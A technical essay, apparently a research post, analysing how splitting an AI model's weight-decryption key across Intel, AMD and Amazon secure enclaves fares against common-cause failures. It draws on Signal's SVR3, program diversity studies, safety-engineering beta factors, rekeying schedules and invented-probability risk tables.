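Suppose the program copies part of its memory into a reply, and the sender specifies how many bytes to copy. If the program doesn't check that number, an attacker who asks for too many bytes gets whatever lies next to the reply in memory, which may include the share. The Heartbleed bug of 2014 leaked secrets from web servers this way. Memory encryption doesn't help, because the processor decrypts memory for the program inside the enclave. Attestation doesn't help either, because the hash is correct. The attacker can send the same message to the Intel, AMD and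 Amazon machines and collect all the shares.

Mistakes in the cryptography or the recovery protocol could be just as damaging. If the program in a system like SVR3 failed to count some PIN guesses, the limit on guesses would fail in all three trust domains at once. The proof behind SVR3 holds only if at least one domain stays secure, and a shared bug might compromise all three.

Dauterman and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their design, writing that "different implementations or formal verification would be necessary" to prevent one bug from compromising several domains.

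### How much code Signal's back ends share

Connell and colleagues describe a single enclave program of about 8,800 lines of C++ that runs on SGX, SEV-SNP and Nitro. Another 5,300 lines of Go run outside the enclaves, in the untrusted part of the system. The code repository matches this description. Signal keeps the enclave code in one directory and uses a separate directory to package it as a virtual machine image for SEV-SNP.

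The versions differ in the code that connects the program to each platform. For example, the SGX version uses the OpenEnclave framework and the Nitro version uses an Amazon library. But they have the same message formats, encrypted connections and guess counter. The same build tools also compile everything in the repository, so a faulty or compromised compiler could affect all three domains.

A bug in the shared program could take a long time to remove. Secrets cannot move directly from an old version of the program to a new one, so each user's app has to make a new backup on the new servers. Connell and colleagues say a new version of the app takes about 90 days to reach all users, and the old servers have to keep running until then. If the old program had a serious bug, Signal would have to leave vulnerable servers running in three clouds or shut them down early. An early shutdown would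 prevent some people who had just lost their phones from recovering their secrets, although Signal has said it would rather lose secrets than expose them.

### Why builders accept a single program

The main reason to run the same program in every enclave is that outsiders can check one program more easily than three. In Dauterman and colleagues' design, users request the hash of the running code from every trust domain and confirm that the hashes match. If at least one domain is honest, the matching hash is the hash of the code running there, and anyone can compare it with the published source.

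Separate programs would have different hashes, but this is a small obstacle because Signal's apps would only need the right measurement for each program. The apps already contain a list of the enclave measurements they accept, and a program for SGX and a disk image for SEV-SNP have different measurements even when they come from the same source code.

Auditing is a larger cost. *Public Report* (Fernick, 2021) describes a security assessment of WhatsApp's system for backing up encryption keys, which took three consultants from NCC Group 35 person-days. Auditing three programs of similar size would take about 105 person-days, and auditors would have to review them again after major updates. That is a lot for a small project, but not for a company protecting the weights of a leading AI model. More code also means more bugs, each of which could expose at least one share.

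Separate programs would not remove the risk from a developer who controls all of them. Dauterman and colleagues warn that a malicious developer could add a back door very hard to detect. For highly sensitive uses, they suggest developers consider giving up the ability to update the code, but then nobody could fix a bug found later.

### Proofs and separate programs

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system satisfies a precise specification. Connell and colleagues did this for the design of SVR3's consensus protocol, which keeps the servers within each domain in agreement even if an attacker restores old memory contents on a few of them. But the proof covers only the design, so the 1,541 lines of C++ that implement it could still contain mistakes.

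Moving code out of an enclave makes the remaining code easier to verify, but it can create new problems. Connell and colleagues considered moving the consensus code out. The record of guesses and users' keys would then be kept in untrusted storage, encrypted with a key that several enclaves shared, and that key would be a new single point of failure.

An enclave that only guards one share of a model's decryption key could be much simpler than SVR3. It would mainly have to check the attestation report of the machine asking for the share, then encrypt the share so that only that machine could read it. Verification should probably start with the report check, because a mistake there could make every enclave give its share to an impostor. A proof would not catch errors in the specification or timing leaks that the specification didn't cover.

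Separately written programs would also work in a threshold scheme. SVR3's domains don't communicate with each other, and its servers don't need the threshold value. Signal could therefore replace the program in one domain without changing the other two, as long as the new program used the same message formats and cryptographic calculations.

The choice between proofs and separate programs depends partly on the threshold. Suppose there is a 2% chance that every version of a program would contain the same exploitable bug, and an 18% chance that any given version has one of its own. Suppose also that formal verification would rule out 90% of these bugs, and that an exploitable bug always exposes the share. These numbers are invented, but they show how the options compare:

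| Software in the three enclaves | Chance that bugs expose a 2-of-3 key | Chance that bugs expose a 3-of-3 key |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary program | 20% | 20% |
| Two programs, one of them in two enclaves | 20% | 5% |
| Three programs | 10% | 2.6% |
| One verified program | 2% | 2% |

A second program does not reduce the risk to a 2-of-3 key, because two enclaves still run the same code and two shares are enough. For a 3-of-3 key, it removes about three quarters of the risk. Verification reduces the risk equally under either threshold. But if it ruled out only half of the bugs, the figure in the last row would be 10%, and three separate programs would be the better choice for a 3-of-3 key. An owner can also verify the code that handles shares and use different software around it.

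### Generating different versions automatically

Software can also produce variants of a program without a separate team for each. *MVTEE* (Qin and Gu, 2025) applies this to AI models running inside TEEs to address bugs in machine-learning software, which a TEE does not prevent. TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning framework, had more than 140 overflow and memory corruption vulnerabilities between 2019 and 2024.

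MVTEE works as follows:

1. A tool divides the model into several consecutive sections.
2. For each section, it generates variants that should give the same results. Some rearrange the calculations, for example by splitting one operation into several smaller ones. Others use different machine-learning software, mathematical libraries or compiler protections.
3. Each variant runs in its own TEE. Another TEE, the monitor, sends the same data to every variant of a section.
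4. The monitor compares their outputs, allowing for small rounding differences. By default it requires all of them to agree, and it can stop the run or replace a variant if they don't.

Qin and Gu tested the system on seven image-recognition models, each divided into five sections. With three variants of one section, throughput fell to between 40% and 80% of the original when the system finished one input before starting the next. Throughput rose to between 1.8 and 3.1 times the original when different sections worked on different inputs at the same time, a gain that came from the parallel work rather than the variants. With three variants of three sections, parallel throughput was about the same as the original.

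The evidence on security is thinner. Qin and Gu list 11 TensorFlow vulnerabilities and the kinds of variant that should counter them. They also discuss FrameFlip, an attack that corrupts a model's results by changing a single bit in the OpenBLAS mathematical library. It does not work on a variant that uses a different library. These examples are plausible, but they do not show how often an attack would work on several variants. MVTEE relies on the idea that a particular exploit affects only one variant. Knight and Leveson rejected a similar assumption for programs written by people.

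The monitor is another source of common-cause failure. It distributes the keys that the variants use to decrypt their files, and Qin and Gu assume that it contains no mistakes. MVTEE also currently supports only SGX and TDX, so all its TEEs come from Intel.

### Why voting does not protect secrets

With three variants, two can outvote a wrong answer from the third, but voting cannot undo the leak of a secret. A variant can also leak through a side channel while giving the right answer, so the monitor would detect no disagreement. Qin and Gu leave side channels out of scope.

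Running three variants of a section also gives a thief three places to steal that section's weights, just as running a model on three vendors' machines does. MVTEE limits the damage by dividing the model so that no variant's TEE holds all of it, and a leak from one TEE exposes only one section. Voting does not provide this protection.

Variants are more useful for a split key if each trust domain runs a different one and holds only its own share, which requires no vote. An exploit that depends on exactly where the program keeps its data might then work in one domain but crash the program in another.

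*DMON* (Voulimeneas, Song and colleagues, 2019) went further and ran variants on machines with different instruction sets, x86-64 and ARMv8. Malicious machine code for one would not run on the other. However, automatic changes to the same source code usually preserve its logic. If the original fails to count a PIN guess, every variant probably will too. MVTEE's better variants use software that different groups wrote, and the closest equivalent for a split key would be a different cryptographic library in each domain. But Jancar and colleagues found the same kind of timing leak in five libraries.

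### Separate programs written by AI

AI coding agents have made it easy to write a second or third program. They save less work on checking the programs, because someone still has to decide whether each one is safe to trust with a share.

Differences in the code are not good evidence that the programs will fail separately. When Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment, programs in different languages often failed on exactly the same inputs. Nogueira and colleagues studied a problem on which 34 faulty programs failed in 16 patterns, yet most of the failures had the same underlying cause.

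Nogueira and colleagues also found more shared failures on edge cases, such as the largest input a program must accept. Their score for how far shared failures exceed chance averaged 2.0 on ordinary tests and 3.4 on edge cases. This is worrying for security because attackers often try extreme inputs first. On ordinary tests, the least similar pair of models scored 0.8 and the most similar pairs scored 2.4, so an owner should at least use models from different developers.

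A second program can also copy mistakes from the first. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes a project that compared two public catalogues of space objects and counted how often they disagreed about whether an object was still in orbit. To catch errors, the project did each count twice, once with Python code and once with queries to a database of linked facts. Both methods gave 932, but the correct figure was about 220.

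Both methods imported the same list of status codes for objects no longer in orbit and treated every other code as meaning that the object was still in orbit. But some codes meant only that a spacecraft had docked with another. One catalogue's record of Gemini 8 ended when it docked, while the other recorded its later landing, so the project wrongly counted a disagreement.

Rovai then showed the faulty code to three Claude models and asked for a second way to do the count, usually specifying that it should be independent. Of 75 attempts, 72 gave 932 again. Neither forbidding the models to share code with the original nor giving them the catalogue's definitions of the codes made much difference. Only one attempt would have exposed the mistake, because it stopped when it reached an unclassified catalogue code.

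This was one task with one family of models, which could not look anything up. The models had also all seen the faulty code, which someone writing a new enclave program would not need to see. The result is therefore mainly a warning against giving an agent the existing program and asking for another version. Translating SVR3's C++ into Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors, could remove bugs like the unchecked length but would probably keep any misunderstanding of the protocol.

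Programs that guard shares could easily have a similar list in common. Attestation checks return status codes, one of which might mean that a processor's firmware is out of date. If every program rejected only the codes on the same list, they would all accept any dangerous code missing from it. Accepting only codes known to be safe would avoid that particular mistake.

Someone also needs to check shared definitions against the vendors' documentation, although this may not catch every error. Rovai's first correction, which came from reading the catalogue's documentation, reduced the number of disagreements to 261, but 42 of those were still false.

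## How often enough enclaves are broken together

Nobody has measured how often attackers break enough TEEs to steal a split key. An owner can still do the calculation with invented numbers to see which ones matter most. These are the rate of common causes and how long a flaw stays open, both of which are hard to measure.

### Three enclaves over five years

Suppose each of three TEEs holds one share, and attackers extract the share from each TEE once a year on average. This rate may not be too pessimistic, since in 2026 researchers published at least seven attacks that worked on AMD's TEE and three that worked on Intel's. Most of these attacks require control of the host or physical access, so the rate is more realistic for a thief inside the cloud company than for an outsider.

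Suppose also that the breaks come at random times, that the TEEs fail independently, and that each break yields one share and then ends. If a TEE breaks *r* times a year on average, the chance of at least one break in *t* years is:

P(at least one break) = 1 − e^(−*rt*)

Without rekeying, a stolen share stays useful for all five years. The thief gets any given share with probability 1 − e^(−5) = 99.3%, and all three with probability 0.993³ = 98%.

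With monthly rekeying, the thief has to get all three in the same month:

- The chance of breaking a given TEE in one month is *p* = 1 − e^(−1/12) = 8.0%.
- The chance of breaking all three in that month is *p*³ = 0.051%.
- The chance that this happens in at least one of 60 months is 1 − (1 − 0.00051)^60 = 3.0%.

A 2-of-3 key is much less secure. The chance of breaking at least two TEEs in a given month is 3*p*² − 2*p*³ = 1.8%, and the chance of this happening at least once in 60 months is 67%. It is this high because about 15 breaks occur in those five years.

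Now add a common cause that exposes all three shares at once, on average once in 20 years. The flaw in attested TLS that SC Media reported in July 2026 shows how this could happen, because an owner might use that protocol with every vendor's enclaves. The chance of such an event in five years is 1 − e^(−5/20) = 22%. Together with the separate breaks, the risk to a 3-of-3 key is:

1 − (1 − 0.030) × (1 − 0.221) = 24%

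So an event that happens one-twentieth as often as a single TEE is broken makes the 3-of-3 key eight times as likely to leak. Faster rekeying does not reduce the 22%, because the thief gets all three current shares at once.

A common cause that affects only two vendors is less serious for a 3-of-3 key. DDRop, for example, works on Intel and AMD, but De Meulemeester and colleagues did not report an attack on Nitro. If such a cause also occurs once in 20 years, it has a 0.42% chance of occurring in a given month. Counting separate breaks as well, the thief then gets both vendors' shares in a month with probability 0.0042 + 0.9958 × 0.080² = 1.05%. Multiplying by 8.0% for the third TEE gives 0.084% a month, or 4.9% over five years.

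| How often the owner rekeys | 3-of-3, separate breaks only | 3-of-3, with a cause that hits two vendors | 3-of-3, with a cause that hits all three | 2-of-3, separate breaks only | 2-of-3, with either cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 98% | 98% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Monthly | 3.0% | 4.9% | 24% | 67% | 74% |
| Weekly | 0.2% | 0.7% | 22% | 24% | 41% |
| Daily | under 0.01% | 0.07% | 22% | 4% | 25% |

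For a 2-of-3 key it makes no difference whether the common cause hits two vendors or three, since two shares are enough.

Frequent rekeying looks practical. Xu and colleagues found that TeeDAO, with 31 machines running Intel TDX, took about 36 seconds to move 1,000 stored secrets to a changed set of machines. An owner protecting a single key could probably rekey every hour. But once the interval is short, nearly all the remaining risk to a 3-of-3 key comes from common causes, so looking for those would help more than rekeying faster.

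### Beta factors

Safety engineers usually include common causes in this kind of calculation with a beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the other components too. If a component fails at rate λ, its rate of separate failures is (1 − β)λ and its rate of common ones is βλ. In the example above, each TEE breaks 1.05 times a year, and 0.05 of those breaks a year come from the common cause, so β is about 5%.

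For programmable electronics, the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives values from 0.5% to 5%, according to exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*. For field equipment such as sensors and valves, the range is 1% to 10%.

Field experience suggests such values can be too low. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They proposed values of 11% for pressure safety valves, 15% for gas and fire detectors, and 20% for fire dampers, compared with 5% to 7% in an industry handbook for the same kinds of equipment. They concluded that earlier reliability predictions may have been too optimistic.

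The next table applies some of these values to the 3-of-3 key, with monthly rekeying and one break per TEE per year in total.

| β | Where engineers use it | Chance of losing the key in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | nowhere; it assumes independence | 3% |
| 0.5% | programmable electronics, lowest value | 5% |
| 5% | programmable electronics, highest value | 24% |
| 10% | field equipment, highest value | 41% |
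| 15% | gas and fire detectors | 54% |
| 20% | fire dampers | 64% |

None of these values comes from secure processors. Hauge and colleagues looked for shared causes within groups of similar equipment, often with the same environment and maintenance staff. Chips from different vendors, in different companies' data centres, should have less in common. However, secure processors face deliberate attacks, which the fire dampers did not. The installations also differed widely, with no common cause failures in some equipment groups and very many in others, so an average value may be a poor guide to a particular system.

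The software experiments give another rough comparison, because the gain from requiring two versions to fail is close to 1/β. The gain was 54 for the 1986 student programs, which corresponds to a β of about 2%, and 7 for the AI-written programs, which corresponds to about 14%.

The 19 published attacks on Intel and AMD listed earlier also give a crude β. Four of the nine that worked on Intel also worked on AMD, which gives 44%. As a share of the 14 that worked on AMD, the same four give 29%. Without the attacks that used memory hardware, the figures fall to one in five and one in ten, both based on a single shared attack, Heckler. Unlike a correlation coefficient, this calculation doesn't need the unknown number of attacks that failed on both vendors, but it still depends on which chips researchers chose to try. These figures are too weak to use as estimates, but they also give an owner no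 reason to assume a β near 1% for Intel and AMD.

The simplest version of the method assumes every common cause affects all the components, which overstates the risk to a 3-of-3 key if most shared flaws affect only two vendors. It also can't represent designs that fail together less often than independent ones would. Bishop describes faults like this in programs for protecting reactors, where one program's fault could only produce a wrong 1 and the other's only a wrong 0, so the two were never wrong together.

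Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) limits the reliability an operator can claim for a single system, however much redundant equipment the system has. ONR's *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023) puts this limit, called a cut-off, at between one failure in 1,000 and one in 100,000 for typical nuclear uses. An operator who needs higher reliability should consider adding a second system of a different design, and has to show that a common cause cannot disable both. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* explains that common causes limit reliability, "not … the number of redundant trains" (a train is one complete set of the equipment).

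The nuclear figures do not apply to enclaves, but the practice would be useful. A key's owner could set a minimum probability of a break for each TEE design, however many machines use it, and multiply probabilities across vendors only after looking for causes they share. The one-in-a-billion figure for a 3-of-3 key in the first section was calculated without that search.

### Flaws that stay open

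The calculation so far assumes that each break yields one share and then ends. That fits a brief intrusion but not a processor flaw, which a thief can keep exploiting until the vendor releases a fix and the cloud company installs it. A thief with working exploits for all three TEEs can take all the current shares at once, so even continuous rekeying would not help.

Suppose a usable flaw appears in each TEE once a year on average and stays open for *D* years. At any moment, a given TEE is open with probability 1 − e^(−*D*). The thief succeeds when one TEE opens while the other two are already open, which happens at a yearly rate of:

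3 × e^(−*D*) × (1 − e^(−*D*))²

If flaws stay open for 30 days, the rate is 3 × 0.921 × 0.079² = 0.017 a year, or about 8% over five years. The five-year risk is about 0.5% if they stay open for a week and roughly 40% for 90 days. These figures assume no common cause of failure. Under these assumptions, a 3-of-3 key is reasonably safe if vendors and cloud companies close flaws within days, but in serious danger if they take three months.

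Recent cases suggest that an owner who treats each patch as the end of a period of weakness may be counting one long period as several short ones. Mior became public before AMD planned to release its firmware fix, which cloud companies then have to install. A fix can also leave related attacks possible. *SKYFALL* explains that its team found gaps in defences AMD had already issued against an earlier family of attacks, and used those gaps to read data from protected virtual machines. XCA describes Mior as corrupting the routing inside AMD's processor "yet again".

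Owners of existing Intel and AMD machines can't patch the weakness in their memory encryption, so *D* for this flaw is the remaining life of the machine. If a thief keeps working interposers in both vendors' machines, the security of a 3-of-3 key depends only on the third TEE. At one break of that TEE a year, the thief has a 99% chance of getting the last share within five years, the same as if the owner had never split the key.

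Stolen attestation keys pose the same kind of problem. Gupta, Kaptchuk and Miers (2026), in *Deploying decryption oracles for fun and non-profit*, warn that some backup systems depend on a small number of vendor keys whose theft would be catastrophic. They propose replacing the backup servers regularly and having each server generate its own independent keys. This limits what a thief can learn from one server. But each rekeying gives anyone who can forge attestation reports another chance to obtain a share, unless the owner accepts only particular machines.

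### Hoarded exploits and faster discovery

Connell and colleagues argue that exploits for all three TEEs are unlikely to be available at about the same time, but this argument is weaker if an attacker saves up exploits. Suppose a government gets a new exploit for each TEE once every five years on average, and each one stays secret and working for three years. On any given day, it has an exploit for a particular TEE with probability 1 − e^(−3/5) = 45%, and for all three with probability 9%.

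That government finds flaws five times less often than the thief in the earlier example, yet it is more dangerous because its exploits keep working for longer. TeeDAO removes machines when their vendor announces a flaw, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that attestation can't detect unannounced flaws. Rekeying still helps against a hoarder who lacks some of the necessary exploits, because a share stolen with one exploit soon expires. It also forces a hoarder to use several valuable exploits at about the same time, which increases the chance that someone notices.

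AI could change how quickly breaks are discovered. If it doubled the rate of separate breaks to two a year per TEE, the risk to a 3-of-3 key with monthly rekeying would rise from 3% to 20%. Doubling the rate of common causes would raise the risk from them from 22% to 39%. Splitting a key between vendors is sensitive to faster discovery because, while breaks are rare, the chance of three separate ones in the same period grows with the cube of the rate.

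The owner could respond by rekeying twice as often, which would bring the 20% down to 6%. This works only against breaks that end quickly. AI should also help vendors find flaws before attackers do and write patches sooner, which would shorten *D*. There is little public evidence on which effect is stronger for TEEs. Defenders probably have the advantage in software and firmware, where they can install a fix in days, and attackers probably have it in silicon, where a fix may have to wait for the next generation of chips.

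AI may also make breaks less independent. The most tedious part of a second attack is often adapting the first to another vendor's chip. An AI agent that can do this in a day would let attackers exploit more of the weaknesses that the chips share. The beta factor could then rise even if the chips stayed the same.

### Designs, not machines

A scheme with many machines can look much safer than it is. TeeDAO's largest test used 61 machines, any 21 of which could rebuild the secret. If each machine independently had an 8% chance of being compromised in a given month, the chance of at least 21 being compromised in the same month would be about 1 in 200 million.

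An exploit for one TEE design may work on every machine that uses it. If three designs have 21, 20 and 20 machines, with one share on each machine, a thief has an 8.6% chance of getting at least 21 shares in a month. Breaking the largest group accounts for 8.0%, and breaking both of the smaller groups instead accounts for the rest. Three exploits, one for each design, would be enough to take all 61 shares.

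Each 61-machine test used only one type of machine, either Intel SGX or Intel TDX. Xu and colleagues ran mixed groups only at smaller sizes, to measure speed. The group of four had two TDX machines and needed two shares to rebuild the secret. The group of seven had three TDX machines and needed three shares. In both groups, a single exploit that worked on all the TDX machines would have exposed the secret.

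The owner can avoid this by choosing the threshold from the number of shares each design holds:

- To make the thief break at least two designs, the threshold must be higher than the largest design's holding. With 21, 20 and 20 machines, that means at least 22 shares.
- To make the thief break all three, it must be higher than the two largest holdings combined, which means at least 42.

With a threshold of 42, the owner loses access whenever any one design is out of service, since the other two together hold at most 41 shares. An ordinary 3-of-3 key has the same trade-off. The additional machines protect against crashes but don't improve secrecy.

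TeeDAO has a related availability problem, because 41 of its 61 machines must agree before it can act. If a vendor announced a flaw and the operator had to remove all 21 machines of the most common design, only 40 would remain. A fourth design would solve both problems at this size, because no design would need more than 16 machines.

It is simpler to give each design one share and keep copies of that share on several machines of the same design, as SVR3 does. The threshold is then the number of designs an attacker must break.

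The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), a common position of bodies from nine countries, warns that running otherwise independent systems on the same computer platform can undo their independence. By that reasoning, SGX and TDX should count as less than two independent designs, because they rely on the same attestation machinery.

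Fewer enclave designs will also be available soon. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, Intel will drop SGX in favour of TDX. Owners who keep a share in SGX will eventually have to move it, and the three types that TeeDAO's prototype supports will be reduced to two. If owners move the share to TDX, Linux will also become a likely common cause of failure for that share and any share in SEV-SNP.

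### One enclave, two vendors or three

The final table compares the main choices, assuming monthly rekeying and a common cause that hits every vendor. The common cause is always 20 times rarer than a separate break of one TEE. The first column of risks assumes one separate break per TEE per year, as before, and the second assumes one every ten years, which may be more realistic for an outside attacker. Each break still ends immediately, and each TEE is out of service 1% of the time.

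| Where the key is | Exposed within five years, frequent breaks | Exposed within five years, rare breaks | Time without the key | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary TEE | over 99% | 41% | 1% | none |
| One hardened TEE, broken a tenth as often | 41% | 5% | 1% | security engineering and guarded premises |
| Two vendors, both shares needed | 47% | 2.9% | 2% | a second cloud and platform |
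| Three vendors, any two shares | 74% | 3.7% | 0.03% | a third cloud and platform |
| Three vendors, all three shares | 24% | 2.5% | 3% | a third cloud and platform |

If breaks are frequent, a 2-of-3 key is a poor choice, and even a single hardened TEE does better. If breaks are rare, most of the risk to every split key comes from the common cause, so the schemes are almost equally secret. A 2-of-3 key then looks attractive because it is available far more of the time. Signal can accept the lower availability of 3-of-3 because most of its users still have the secret on their phones and can make a new backup if a trust domain fails. An AI company would need an equally safe second copy of its key before it could accept the same risk of losing one.

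An owner could harden a single TEE by running a very small program in it, on a machine that no other customer uses, in a building the owner controls. To match the 3-of-3 key in either column, these measures would have to make breaks about 20 times rarer. The required improvement is roughly 1/β, so a fivefold improvement would be enough with a β of 20%. An owner who believes that vendors share many weaknesses should therefore put more money into hardening. The owner can also combine the two approaches, because most measures that harden one enclave can be repeated in the others.

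Splitting a key adds little to running costs. TeeDAO's mixed group of four machines handled about 25,000 writes a second, compared with 36,000 for four TDX machines, but a key that the owner needs only when a server starts up hardly needs that speed. Staff time is probably the larger expense, since each platform has its own security notices, firmware updates and attestation rules. A team too small to keep up with three vendors might leave flaws unfixed for longer, which could reduce secrecy by more than the third vendor adds.

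Whether a third vendor is worth having depends mostly on what it shares with the other two. In the table, when breaks are rare, going from two vendors to a 3-of-3 key across three reduces the risk only from 2.9% to 2.5%, because the common cause affects all of them. If the cause affected only the first two, adding an unaffected third would reduce the risk to about 0.02%. Pairing the unaffected vendor with just one of the others would give a risk of 0.4%.

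For an owner worried about insiders with access to the machines, this favours pairing Intel or AMD with Nitro on Amazon's own Graviton processors over pairing Intel with AMD. However, outsiders have tested Nitro much less than Intel or AMD.
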